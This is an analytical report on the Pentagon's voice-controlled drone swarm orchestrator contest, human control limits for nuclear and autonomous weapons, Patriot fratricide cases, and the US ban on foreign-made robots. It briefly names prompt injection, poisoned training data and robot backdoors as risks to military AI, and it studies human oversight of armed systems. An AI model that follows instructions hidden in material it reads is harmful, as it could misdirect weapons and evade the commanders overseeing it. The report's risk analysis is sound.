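On 13 January 2026 the Pentagon opened a contest for software that would let one person command a group of unmanned vehicles by voice. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU, 2026), which brings commercial technology into the US military, offered up to $100 million in prizes for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator". It ran the contest with the US Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, part of Special Operations Command. The announcement covers drones, boats and ground vehicles and does not mention humanoids. However, the contest aims to connect language models to a command system, and the same software could direct humanoids.

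### One person, many machines

Each drone currently needs at least one trained person to control it in all but the simplest tasks, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026). Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) argues that American commanders cannot spare a trained operator for every drone, so buying more drones solves only part of their problem. Engineers at NIWC Atlantic, a US Navy technology centre, describe having one operator control air, surface and underwater vehicles as a "force multiplier".

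Speech is practical in a fight because people talk faster than they type, and soldiers want to keep their hands on a weapon and their eyes on their surroundings. But TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* questions whether voice will speed up command or just add another layer of interface.

The Navy's earlier SWARM trials used only about a dozen autonomous boats in very simple manoeuvres. On 8 January 2026, in a Pentagon experiment called Swarm Forge, a lead drone and three expendable attack drones struck three simulated tanks within seconds. Auterion, which supplied the software, told Breaking Defense that one person had chosen the targets and left the details to the AI. The orchestrator would also have to coordinate different kinds of vehicle and change the plan when circumstances change.

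### How a humanoid could join

NextGen Defense reports that DIU wanted only software, which had to work with existing military vehicles and need little modification for each new type. According to an unsigned summary by AI Spectrum India, the software should choose actions from "platform playbooks", which appear to be lists of what each kind of vehicle can do. A humanoid's list might include walking to a point, carrying a box and sending back a picture. Once engineers had written that list, the orchestrator could assign jobs to the humanoid as well as to the boats and drones. Velocity Explorations, one of the winners of the US Army's humanoid competition, is already working on similar software.

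The effects of a bad order are limited when a boat accepts only a course and a speed. A humanoid with a vision-language-action model could instead receive a sentence such as "bring the crate from the truck", which its model would interpret after another model had already interpreted the spoken order. A mistake by either model could misdirect the robot.

### From the order to the report

One of the Pentagon's sample orders, "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east", goes through six steps. USVs are unmanned surface vessels.

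Speech recognition turns the spoken order into text. Gunfire, engine noise or an unfamiliar accent can cause errors in the words. "Five" and "nine" sound alike on a poor radio, so soldiers say "niner" for nine. Recognising "five" as "nine" here would send the boats four kilometres too far. According to Breaking Defense, voice control is probably the hardest part of the project.

**Intent.** A language model works out who should do what. "All" could mean the boats under this commander or every boat on the map. Another sample order tells vehicles to hold position and "wait for further tasking unless a threat crosses Line Bravo", but doesn't define a threat or specify what to do when one crosses. A menu would require the operator to fill in those details before continuing. Strachan, in *Team Players*, warns that language models tend to fill gaps with their own assumptions, so the commander may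 not notice that anything was missing.

**Planning.** The software combines the intent with maps, positions and sensor data. A false position signal could cause it to plan a route across rocks, and it could mistake a decoy for the threat at Line Bravo. An enemy could also hide instructions in material that the model reads, an attack called prompt injection. Strachan lists prompt injection and poisoned training data among the risks.

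The software converts the plan into a separate order for each boat, in a format the boat accepts. Digital signatures would block orders forged by an outsider, but not a mistranslated order or one from an intruder inside the orchestrator, because the software would sign both as usual.

Strachan imagines an underwater battle in which an officer adds a spoken authorisation code to an order to strike. If the same code worked twice, an enemy could record it and play it back. The system would need a new code each time, or an approval that does not depend on speech.

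Once the boats are moving, jamming or limited bandwidth may interrupt the link, so a boat may never receive an order to stop. The DIU guidance quoted by Breaking Defense requires software that works with intermittent connectivity, and that software may eventually have to run without cloud access.

The boats report their positions and what they have done. If the screen keeps showing a boat where it was at last contact, the commander may think it is still obeying. The guidance calls for "preventing false assumptions of control". In Strachan's battle, an underwater vehicle attacks by blowing itself up, so its silence afterwards could mean that the attack succeeded or that its radio broke. The officer sensibly asks the other vehicles to assess the damage.

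### Fifty orders at 99%

Suppose a commander's sentence leads to separate orders for 50 vehicles, and the software translates each order correctly 99% of the time. The 99% is an assumption, since DIU has not published an error rate. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 orders are right is 0.99 to the 50th power, or about 60%. There is a 31% chance of exactly one wrong order and a 9% chance of two or more. For all 50 to be right 99% of the time, the software could make only about one error in 5,000 orders.

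A person could check the orders before the software sends them. If the checker catches nine errors in ten, the chance that all 50 orders are right rises to 95%, or to 78% if the checker catches only half. But at five seconds an order, checking takes more than four minutes, which brings back some of the work the software was supposed to remove. A checker who finds only one bad order in a hundred will probably also start to skim.

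The errors may not be independent. If one model interprets the sentence once and every vehicle's order follows from that interpretation, one mistake affects them all:

| Arrangement | Chance that all 50 orders are right | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, no check | 60% | One or two vehicles go astray |
| Independent errors, checker catches half | 78% | One vehicle goes astray |
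| Independent errors, checker catches nine in ten | 95% | One vehicle goes astray |
| One shared interpretation, right 99% of the time, no check | 99% | All 50 vehicles go wrong together |

The first and last rows have the same average number of wrong orders, 0.5 per command. When all the boats act on a shared interpretation, the errors happen together, which is a common-cause failure. A commander can usually correct one stray boat, but 50 boats heading the wrong way could leave a harbour undefended.

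Confirmation works better against the shared error, because the person has one interpretation to check and 50 arrows pointing west on a map are hard to miss. If the person notices nine times in ten, the whole fleet goes wrong in only one command in 1,000. But separate, simple software has to draw the map from the actual orders. If the language model writes its own summary, it could write "east" above a set of orders to go west. A second copy of the model would also be a poor checker, since it would probably misread the same phrases. Confirmation wouldn't help much against false sensor data either, because the person checking the plan may be looking at the same false data.

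Humanoids that interpret their orders a second time would do worse. If each of the two interpretations is right 99% of the time and all errors are independent, all 50 robots get the right instruction about 37% of the time.

### Who took part, and on what terms

Most of what is known about the competitors comes from Bloomberg's reporting, much of which relies on unnamed people. One of these reports, carried by the Los Angeles Times as *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026), said that at least two successful bids included OpenAI's technology. Applied Intuition, a defence contractor, led one of these bids and would supply the interface and some of the digital commands. Sierra Nevada Corporation would integrate the system, and Noda AI would provide the software that controls the drones.

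OpenAI did not enter a bid of its own and called its involvement cursory. Its model would translate spoken commands into digital instructions, but would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. One of Bloomberg's sources said OpenAI would provide only its open-source model, not its most advanced ones. OpenAI promised to ensure that any use complied with its policies. That may be difficult, because a military contractor can run an open model on its own computers, where OpenAI cannot see how the contractor uses it.

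SpaceX and its AI subsidiary xAI accepted no such limit and were working together on the whole project, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. Their owner, Elon Musk, had signed a 2015 open letter warning about autonomous weapons. Palantir, which makes data software for armies, also advanced in the contest.

Google also advanced, but it told the government on 11 February that it was withdrawing. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google officially cited a lack of resources, and CNews' *Google отказалась от создания системы голосового управления роем БПЛА по заказу Пентагона* (2026) adds that this reason appeared in Google's records only after it had withdrawn. A spokesperson said the company preferred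 projects where its models were most effective, but did not answer questions about the review. Some staff who had worked on the bid were disappointed.

Google remained willing to do other military work after the withdrawal. It later signed a contract to supply AI models to the Pentagon for any "lawful governmental purpose", despite a protest letter from more than 600 employees, according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*.

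Anthropic submitted a proposal to a drone swarm contest while it was arguing with the Pentagon over military use of its models, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). Anthropic wanted guarantees that the military would not use its models for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons without adequate human oversight. The South Korean outlet Newspim, citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic believed its proposal stayed within those limits. The Pentagon did not select it. The wider dispute ended with the Pentagon declaring the company a "supply chain risk" and Anthropic suing.

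Several defence officials were also worried, and told Bloomberg that generative AI should only translate orders, not control how the drones behave. Some people familiar with the contest feared that it would turn speech into operational decisions without a human in the loop.

Limiting the model to translation is sensible for an order like "move 5 kilometers east", which leaves little to decide. It restricts the model much less for the order about Line Bravo, because how the model defines "threat" also determines when the vehicles will stop waiting. Bloomberg reported that a diagram in Applied Intuition's bid placed OpenAI's software inside the orchestrator, between the human operator and the machines. OpenAI could keep its promise not to choose targets and still supply software that mistranslates which targets the commander meant.

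### Ten months later, no winner

The contest had five phases, starting with software development and moving later to live vehicles. Vendors that failed a phase were eliminated. Later phases called for "target-related awareness and sharing" and ultimately "launch to termination", so an interface first used to move boats could later be used in an attack.

The phases were supposed to take six months. On 19 November 2026, ten months after the launch, the Department of War announced that it had "advanced" the programme. The department tested entries live and considered whether they reduced the operator's workload and worked with different vehicles, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) names no winner and reports that the department will publish results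 when the challenge is complete. Until then, nobody outside the programme can tell how often the software misunderstood an order. An operator's workload could fall because the software is good or because the operator has stopped checking it, so the results would need to include errors as well as workload.

Scout AI, a Californian start-up, says that its Fury Orchestrator turns a commander's spoken intent into tasks for ground vehicles and drones. NextGen Defense describes Fury as a system for strike missions that checks the plan before assigning roles, then follows progress, changes tasks and writes a report. That account relies on the company's claims and a promotional video, so it is weak evidence of how reliably AI agents can direct armed vehicles. Military Embedded Systems reports that Scout AI is one of three firms sharing about $15.5 million in US Army agreements to add self-driving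 software to infantry vehicles, but those agreements do not show that Fury works.

### Separating the model from the weapon

A ban on internet connections would do little to prevent mistranslated orders. The Pentagon wants an orchestrator that can run without the cloud, and a model that mistranslates "all" will make the same mistake on a computer in a truck. Separating the language model from the weapons would help more. The model could translate movement orders, while firing would require a fixed command that an authenticated person sends through a different control, so a misheard sentence might move a boat to the wrong place but could not fire its gun.

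In DIU's statement, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, said that the human, as "the ethical decision maker", must always understand what the system is doing and why. He also wanted to act at greater speed. An operator who has to understand what 50 vehicles are doing and approve each shot will slow them down, so an army might resist this requirement.

The separation is also harder to make with the cheap, expendable drones that the department wants to use in large numbers. When a drone attacks by flying into its target, an order to move there can amount to an order to strike. The lock would have to be on the warhead and keep it from arming until a person approved. The separation is harder still with a humanoid that can handle ordinary firearms, because it could pick up a rifle that has no such lock.

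## Limits already set for nuclear command and autonomous weapons

An army can install a lock that keeps a weapon from firing until a person approves, but it can later remove that lock. Governments have written a few limits meant to outlast such choices. The clearest limits cover nuclear weapons, but they are closer to political promises than to law. For other weapons, the United States has its own rule, and the countries that met in Geneva in November 2026 gave themselves two more years to work on an international one.

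### Nuclear weapons

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called this the first such statement by the two countries. China's official summary of the meeting made the same point, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

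The statement has no legal force. It came without inspections or penalties, and either government could drop it at any time. It also covers only the decision to use the weapons, leaving out the systems that detect an attack or pass on the order.

Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The safeguards it lists include validating messages from commanders and "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This principle means a person must act before a launch can go ahead, so silence or a missed deadline cannot count as consent.

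Congress enacted the section, but under the title "Sense of Congress", according to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in a database of AI laws. Congress usually uses that label for an opinion. The policy is addressed to the US government and carries no penalty. Encode, a campaign group that helped to draft it, claims in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it ensures final authorisation stays under human control. That claim is too strong, because the policy only sets out what "should" happen.

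The broadest limit, a UN General Assembly resolution, is also the weakest. The Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the voting record for *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025). The operative text, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026), demands "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons until states have eliminated the weapons, but a General Assembly resolution of this kind is only a recommendation. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) points out that every nuclear-armed state abstained or voted against it.

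The United States was among the nine countries that opposed the nuclear resolution. It also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation's fear that the broader text would lead towards "a global governance regime". In the nuclear resolution, the United States may therefore have objected more to UN supervision than to human control, which the previous administration had endorsed in Lima and Congress had written into policy.

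The three limits would treat particular uses of AI differently:

| Use of AI | Biden–Xi statement | US section 1638 | UN resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that an attack has begun | Not covered | Allowed if the safeguards stay intact | Allowed under human control and oversight |
| Checking that an order is genuine | Not covered | Must not weaken the check | Allowed under human control and oversight |
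| Launching if nobody answers in time | Probably contrary to it | Contrary to it | Contrary to it |
| Choosing to launch | Contrary to it | Contrary to it | Contrary to it |

The second row matters most for a debate about connections, because a forged or wrongly authenticated order could start a war even if the president had made no decision. Only the American and UN texts cover this risk.

No public source shows a humanoid robot connected to nuclear command, and none of these three limits mentions robots. A nuclear command system has no obvious use for a machine with legs and hands. A humanoid is more likely to work near the weapons themselves, perhaps as a guard or an aircraft mechanic. None of the three limits would clearly restrict the network links of a robot that serviced a bomber.

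### What the American directive requires

The main US rule for other weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also applies to remotely operated armed machines, so it would cover a humanoid with a rifle whether a person or software controlled it.

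The directive binds the department and the armed forces under it, but the department can rewrite it without asking Congress, and officials can obtain waivers. AGORA lists a legislative provision that would require the defence secretary to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days, giving the reason and how long the waiver will last.

The human judgement requirement governs a weapon's design and does not require a person to approve each shot. The word "appropriate" leaves room for a great deal of automation. Britain and NATO use similar language. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes the British standard as "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's as "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The wording is vague for a practical reason, since a gun that defends a ship against missiles may have only seconds to fire, while a patrol at a checkpoint may have minutes. But the vagueness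 also lets a commander who wants less human involvement argue that less is appropriate.

The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The update lengthened it from 15 pages to 24 and added a working group and a flowchart of go/no-go decisions, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits in it.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered another update. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, which ran out in early September, and called for a review every year after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. No new version seems to have been published since, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

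Just Security recommends tighter definitions in the update, because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right, alongside the drone that delivers the explosive. Under that definition, a voice command layer that could choose targets would need a weapons review even if it ran on a laptop with no gun attached. This approach is better for groups of robots, because a reviewer who examined each robot separately could miss an error that affects all of them.

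Trump's memorandum also comes close to limiting connections. It requires the government to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that US forces depend on, or "materially modify" it without federal knowledge and approval. A humanoid that installs every update its maker sends would seem to violate that requirement. The army could solve this by checking each update first. But the maker also couldn't simply switch off a hijacked robot from its own servers, and the delay in stopping it might be dangerous.

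Other American documents point towards less human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, describes a revision of the US targeting doctrine that the military approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and a possible need for completely autonomous systems. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both accounts may be accurate, since the doctrine's chapter is about the future. But the Pentagon could greatly reduce human involvement without breaking a rule that requires only appropriate judgement.

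Some evidence suggests that the Pentagon doesn't always follow its less strict rules. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors surveyed one official from each of 10 AI projects, out of more than 300. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's 2021 guidelines on responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate, and some were at an early stage. The guidelines are also separate from Directive 3000.09, so the survey doesn't show that anyone broke the directive. The Pentagon has less excuse for understaffing the office that helps teach the guidelines, which had permission to hire 10 people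 but had filled only three of the posts.

### Two more years in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, has protocols on weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a weapon is autonomous if it can select and attack targets after activation without further human approval. This definition doesn't depend on the weapon's shape. A humanoid whose rifle a person fires by remote control would not meet it, but would if an over-the-air update let the robot pick its own targets.

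The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the countries gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. The group had already agreed on elements that the instrument could contain, but the conference made almost no progress on its legal force.

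About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections also forced the cancellation of several meetings earlier in the week.

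The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with restrictions on the rest. It pointed out that 163 states had backed a call in a General Assembly committee in October to negotiate an instrument. A year earlier, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) had passed by 164 votes to 6. The obstacle is evidently the veto in Geneva, which another large majority in New York will not remove.

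Existing law requires anyone who uses an armed robot to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Unlike most of the limits above, these duties are legally binding, but they don't specify how much of the work a person has to do.

### When the person approves the mistake

All these limits rely on a person making a real decision. Critics warned at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 that AI may produce targets faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The problem is older than today's AI. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people.

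Patriot's radar tracks an object and its computer classifies it. The crew, in a control van, can approve each launch or set the system to fire unless they stop it. In the early hours of 23 March, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. They sent the coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

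The British Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings in 2004. The board judged the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile too broad, because the programmers had based them on weapons from around the world rather than on the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery and saw less of the surrounding air traffic. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly if they had had a fuller picture.

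On 2 April a Patriot battery in Iraq mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the first version of Directive 3000.09, describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). The officer in charge told the crew to bring the launchers to readiness but did not order them to fire. Because the system was in automatic mode, it launched as soon as the launchers were ready.

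In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found that the system worked largely automatically and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. The identification equipment had performed poorly, a weakness already known from exercises, and air defence units shared much less information than people generally assumed. The task force recommended giving operators more control.

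It also counted about 41,000 allied flights during the main fighting, against nine ballistic missile attacks. Trusting the software was dangerous because flights so greatly outnumbered attacks. If, hypothetically, the computer had mistaken one flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms and at most nine real ones. More than four in five alarms would have been wrong, even though the computer had classified 99.9% of the flights correctly. A crew member looking at a single alarm had no way to see the imbalance between flights and attacks.

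The person in the loop when the Tornado crew died could have refused to fire, but nearly everything he knew about the target came from the machine he was supposed to be checking. The operator of an armed humanoid could easily be in the same position, looking at a shaky picture of a man in a doorway labelled "armed". Most people in an occupied building may be civilians, so even a good classifier could produce mostly false alarms there. A second source of information about the target would help the operator more than an extra approval step.

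The same weakness affects the nuclear limits. A president who relied on an AI system's warning of an attack, with only minutes to respond, would still decide whether to use nuclear weapons, as Biden and Xi wanted, but would have little basis for rejecting the warning.

The Tornado case also suggests that disconnecting military machines can make them less safe. The battery lacked some of the links it should have had, which made the mistake more likely. An armed robot with no incoming data might likewise fire on friendly soldiers whose positions other units knew. A link that delivered only friendly positions, in a fixed format that the robot could not interpret as an order, would reduce that risk without giving an intruder much control.

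### Why the nuclear limits are hard to copy

A rule requiring a person to decide whether to use nuclear weapons is easy to write because the decision is rare and a state normally reserves it for one leader or a very small group. A ban on connecting a humanoid robot to a command system is harder to write because it would have to specify which of the robot's many links it covers and whether an officer's spoken order counts as a link. Armies could keep using any link the ban left out.

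Governments also have a selfish reason to keep the nuclear promise. Few leaders would want a machine to start a nuclear war, so a state may well keep people in charge of launches whether or not its rivals do. With armed robots, the incentive is often the opposite, because enemy jamming gives an army a reason to let the robots decide on their own. The Lima statement is therefore weak evidence that the same two governments would keep a similar promise about humanoids.

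Checking such a promise would be difficult too. Inspectors can count missile launchers, but they cannot tell by looking at a robot whether it waits for approval. A state could let inspectors record a digital fingerprint of the approved software and compare it with what the robots are running. This would require access to the weapons' computers, which armies are very reluctant to give. Even reading the code might not be enough, because when a neural network selects the targets, its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that nobody can interpret reliably.

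A physical lock on the firing circuit, which opens only when a separate receiver gets a person's approval, would be easier to inspect than software because it does one simple thing. Inspectors would still need to know that no one had bypassed it since their last visit. This would be harder to establish with software, because an army could replace the approved version across a whole fleet overnight and restore it before the inspectors returned.

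## The American ban on new foreign-made robots

On 28 July 2026 the United States barred new models of foreign-made mobile robots, including humanoids, from its market. Officials justified the ban mainly by the risks of a robot's network connection, but whether a new networked robot is legal depends on where its maker builds it and buys the parts. A government can check where a robot was made much more easily than how its software behaves.

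### How the ban works

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates devices that emit radio waves, so it can keep a robot off the market by refusing to approve its electronics. The ban came about in four steps.

1. On 27 July an interagency body that the White House had convened sent the FCC a National Security Determination, a formal finding that foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" pose an unacceptable risk. It sent another on power inverters.
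2. The next day the FCC added both products to its Covered List. A fact sheet from the FCC (2026) explains that the commission cannot change this list on its own and must carry out such findings.
3. Equipment on the list cannot receive an equipment authorisation, the FCC's approval for a model. Applicants have to certify that their product is not on the list.
4. Without an authorisation, companies may not import, market or sell most electronic devices in the United States.

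The FCC had already listed foreign drones in December 2025 and foreign consumer routers in March 2026. Chinese exports of civilian drones to the United States fell by 60% to 70% after the drone maker DJI was listed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban*. A listing can evidently reduce trade quickly, even though older models stay legal.

The determination names two risks: a supply chain that could fail the American economy and military, and a cybersecurity threat to critical infrastructure. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) summarises the incidents cited in the determination. In early 2026 a vulnerability exposed the cameras, microphones and home maps of thousands of household robots, reportedly as many as 7,000. UniPwn, the Bluetooth flaw in Unitree's robots, raised the prospect of a "humanoid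 botnet", a group of hijacked robots controlled by one intruder. An April 2025 report described a possible built-in backdoor in foreign robot dogs that gave outsiders full control. These incidents are good evidence that networked robots are insecure, but they all involve foreign-made robots, so they cannot show whether American ones are safer.

### Which robots count

An advanced robotic device, under the definition quoted in Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List* (2026), moves on the ground, operates at a distance from a human, and weighs more than 4.4 pounds (about two kilograms), including any docking station. It also has a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits a second, and software that controls its movement, data collection or remote commands. The software may run on the robot or on a distant server. Robot vacuums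 and lawn mowers count if they meet these conditions, but cars, drones, medical devices and fixed factory arms do not.

A foreign robot with no network connection would therefore fall outside the ban, which gives makers a small incentive to keep their robots offline. The 200-kilobit limit is harder to defend. A slightly slower link could carry one of the G1's 4.5-kilobyte status reports in about a fifth of a second, and an order to walk forward in far less. The limit makes some sense as a safeguard against high-quality video being sent from inside a home, but not against remote control.

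The ban takes its definition of "foreign-produced" from American procurement law. A robot counts as domestic only if it is made in the United States and American parts make up more than 65% of the cost of its components, or 75% from 2029. The company's nationality does not matter. According to Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters* (2026), the ban covers robots that an American company builds in Canada or Japan, but may not cover a foreign design built in the United States.

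Actuators, the motorised joints that move a robot's limbs, show how the cost test works. In 2025 a set for one humanoid cost about $22,000 from China and $58,000 from elsewhere, according to Morgan Stanley figures in UA.News' *China to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29* (2026). If an American factory bought the Chinese set and everything else at home, the American parts would have to cost more than about $41,000 for the robot to count as domestic, or $66,000 from 2029. A foreign radio module costing $50 would hardly affect the calculation, although an intruder is much more likely to get in through the radio than through an actuator. The test measures dependence on foreign suppliers reasonably well, but it is a poor measure of how easily someone could take over the robot.

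A separate FCC rule covers some of the electronics. Since 13 October 2026, the commission has refused to authorise devices containing "logic-bearing" parts from certain companies on the Covered List, such as Huawei. It soon blocked two products with chips from a Huawei subsidiary, according to The Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026). The FCC defined the list's robot entry by place of production and named no robot maker, so the entry does not bring Unitree's parts under this rule.

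### Exceptions, older models and updates

Only the Department of War can exempt a robot. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains that applicants must disclose their owners, their suppliers and the origin of the robot's design and software. They must also submit a plan for moving production to the United States, including hiring, factory space and investment. Applications close on 1 January 2028.

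The first exceptions, granted in September 2026, went to the Swedish company Husqvarna for lawn mowers and the Indian company ANSCER for warehouse robots, according to Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers* (2026). Neither exception expires as long as the company keeps to its production plan and the government continues to vet its products. Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) lists five more by late October, including a floor cleaner and a South Korean firm's guided vehicles, and describes none of them as a humanoid. The government assesses the security risk of each application, but a company could also lose its exception for failing to build a factory, a failure that would not make its robots easier to hack.

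The ban applies only to new models. Owners can keep the robots they have, and Unitree can go on selling any model that the FCC authorised before 28 July. The ban still covers a model that was already in a warehouse but had no authorisation by that date.

Under a rule from December 2025, the listing would have blocked even security patches for robots already on the market. On the day of the listing, the FCC waived that rule for software updates until at least 1 January 2029 (FCC, *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions*, 2026). The waiver covers updates that reduce harm to consumers, including any that keep a robot working.

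This was sensible, because owners would otherwise have been unable to fix known flaws. But it also leaves foreign makers' update links open for at least 29 months. Minor changes generally don't require an FCC filing, so robots may install new software that no official has seen. An update from the maker's own server would be one of the easiest ways to take over a robot remotely.

Hardware changes need a separate waiver, and the FCC granted the first one for a robot in the autumn. A maker may therefore have to ask permission to replace an insecure radio chip in an existing model.

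The FCC has also proposed cutting the number of foreign robots that companies may import for research and development from 4,000 to 40. This would leave American laboratories with fewer unapproved models to test for flaws like those in the G1, although they could still buy approved ones.

### Three bills in Congress

The ban does not affect what federal agencies buy or use. Two bills would restrict this, at least for Chinese humanoids, and a third would put a different kind of listing into law.

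| Measure | What it restricts | Whose robots | Last confirmed stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered List entry | Import and sale of new models | Any foreign-made mobile robot, including those from allies | In force since 28 July 2026 |
| GUARD Act (H.R. 9129) | Import and sale of new models | Two- and four-legged robots from companies tied to "countries of concern" | Referred to a House committee on 3 June 2026 |
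| American Security Robotics Act | Federal purchase and use | Most humanoids from Chinese firms | Introduced in the Senate |
| Section 163 of the House defence bill | Pentagon purchases | Humanoids from foreign adversaries | Passed by the House on 22 July 2026 |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Guarding the U.S. against Adversarial Robotics Dominance Act of 2026* (2026), or GUARD Act, would give a national security agency one year to decide whether the robots the act covers pose an unacceptable risk. If the agency missed the deadline, the FCC would have to list them all, which would lead to a ban. The agency therefore could not protect a maker by delaying its review.

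Within eight weeks, the July determination did much of what this bill proposed, but the bill would also cover software designed to control the robots, which the Covered List entry covers only as part of a foreign-made machine. It would also cover companies that share or license technology with a firm from a country of concern. A robot built in Ohio under licence from a Chinese maker could therefore be allowed under the July determination and still fall under the GUARD Act. Unlike the July determination, the bill exempts NATO allies.

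Section 163 is also called the GUARD Act, here short for "Guarding Unregulated AI Robots from Deployment". Chen (2026), in *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*, described the House vote as a ban on the military using Chinese robots. But according to Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Robotics Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026), the section covers only buying them, and it may add little to existing limits on Pentagon purchases.

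The defence bill has moved slowly in the Senate. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that an attempt to open debate on 14 July failed by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. As of mid-October, only a committee had passed the Senate's version, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The two chambers usually settle on a final text in December and could still change or drop section 163.

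Democrat Chuck Schumer and Republican Tom Cotton introduced the American Security Robotics Act. The Fox News opinion article *Could the next Chinese threat walk into your kitchen* describes it as a pending bill that would effectively stop the government from buying or operating most Chinese humanoids. Because the bill covers operation, it could apply to robots that agencies already own. This probably matters more for network security than a ban on purchases does, because the known flaws are in the older robots.

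### Security or competition?

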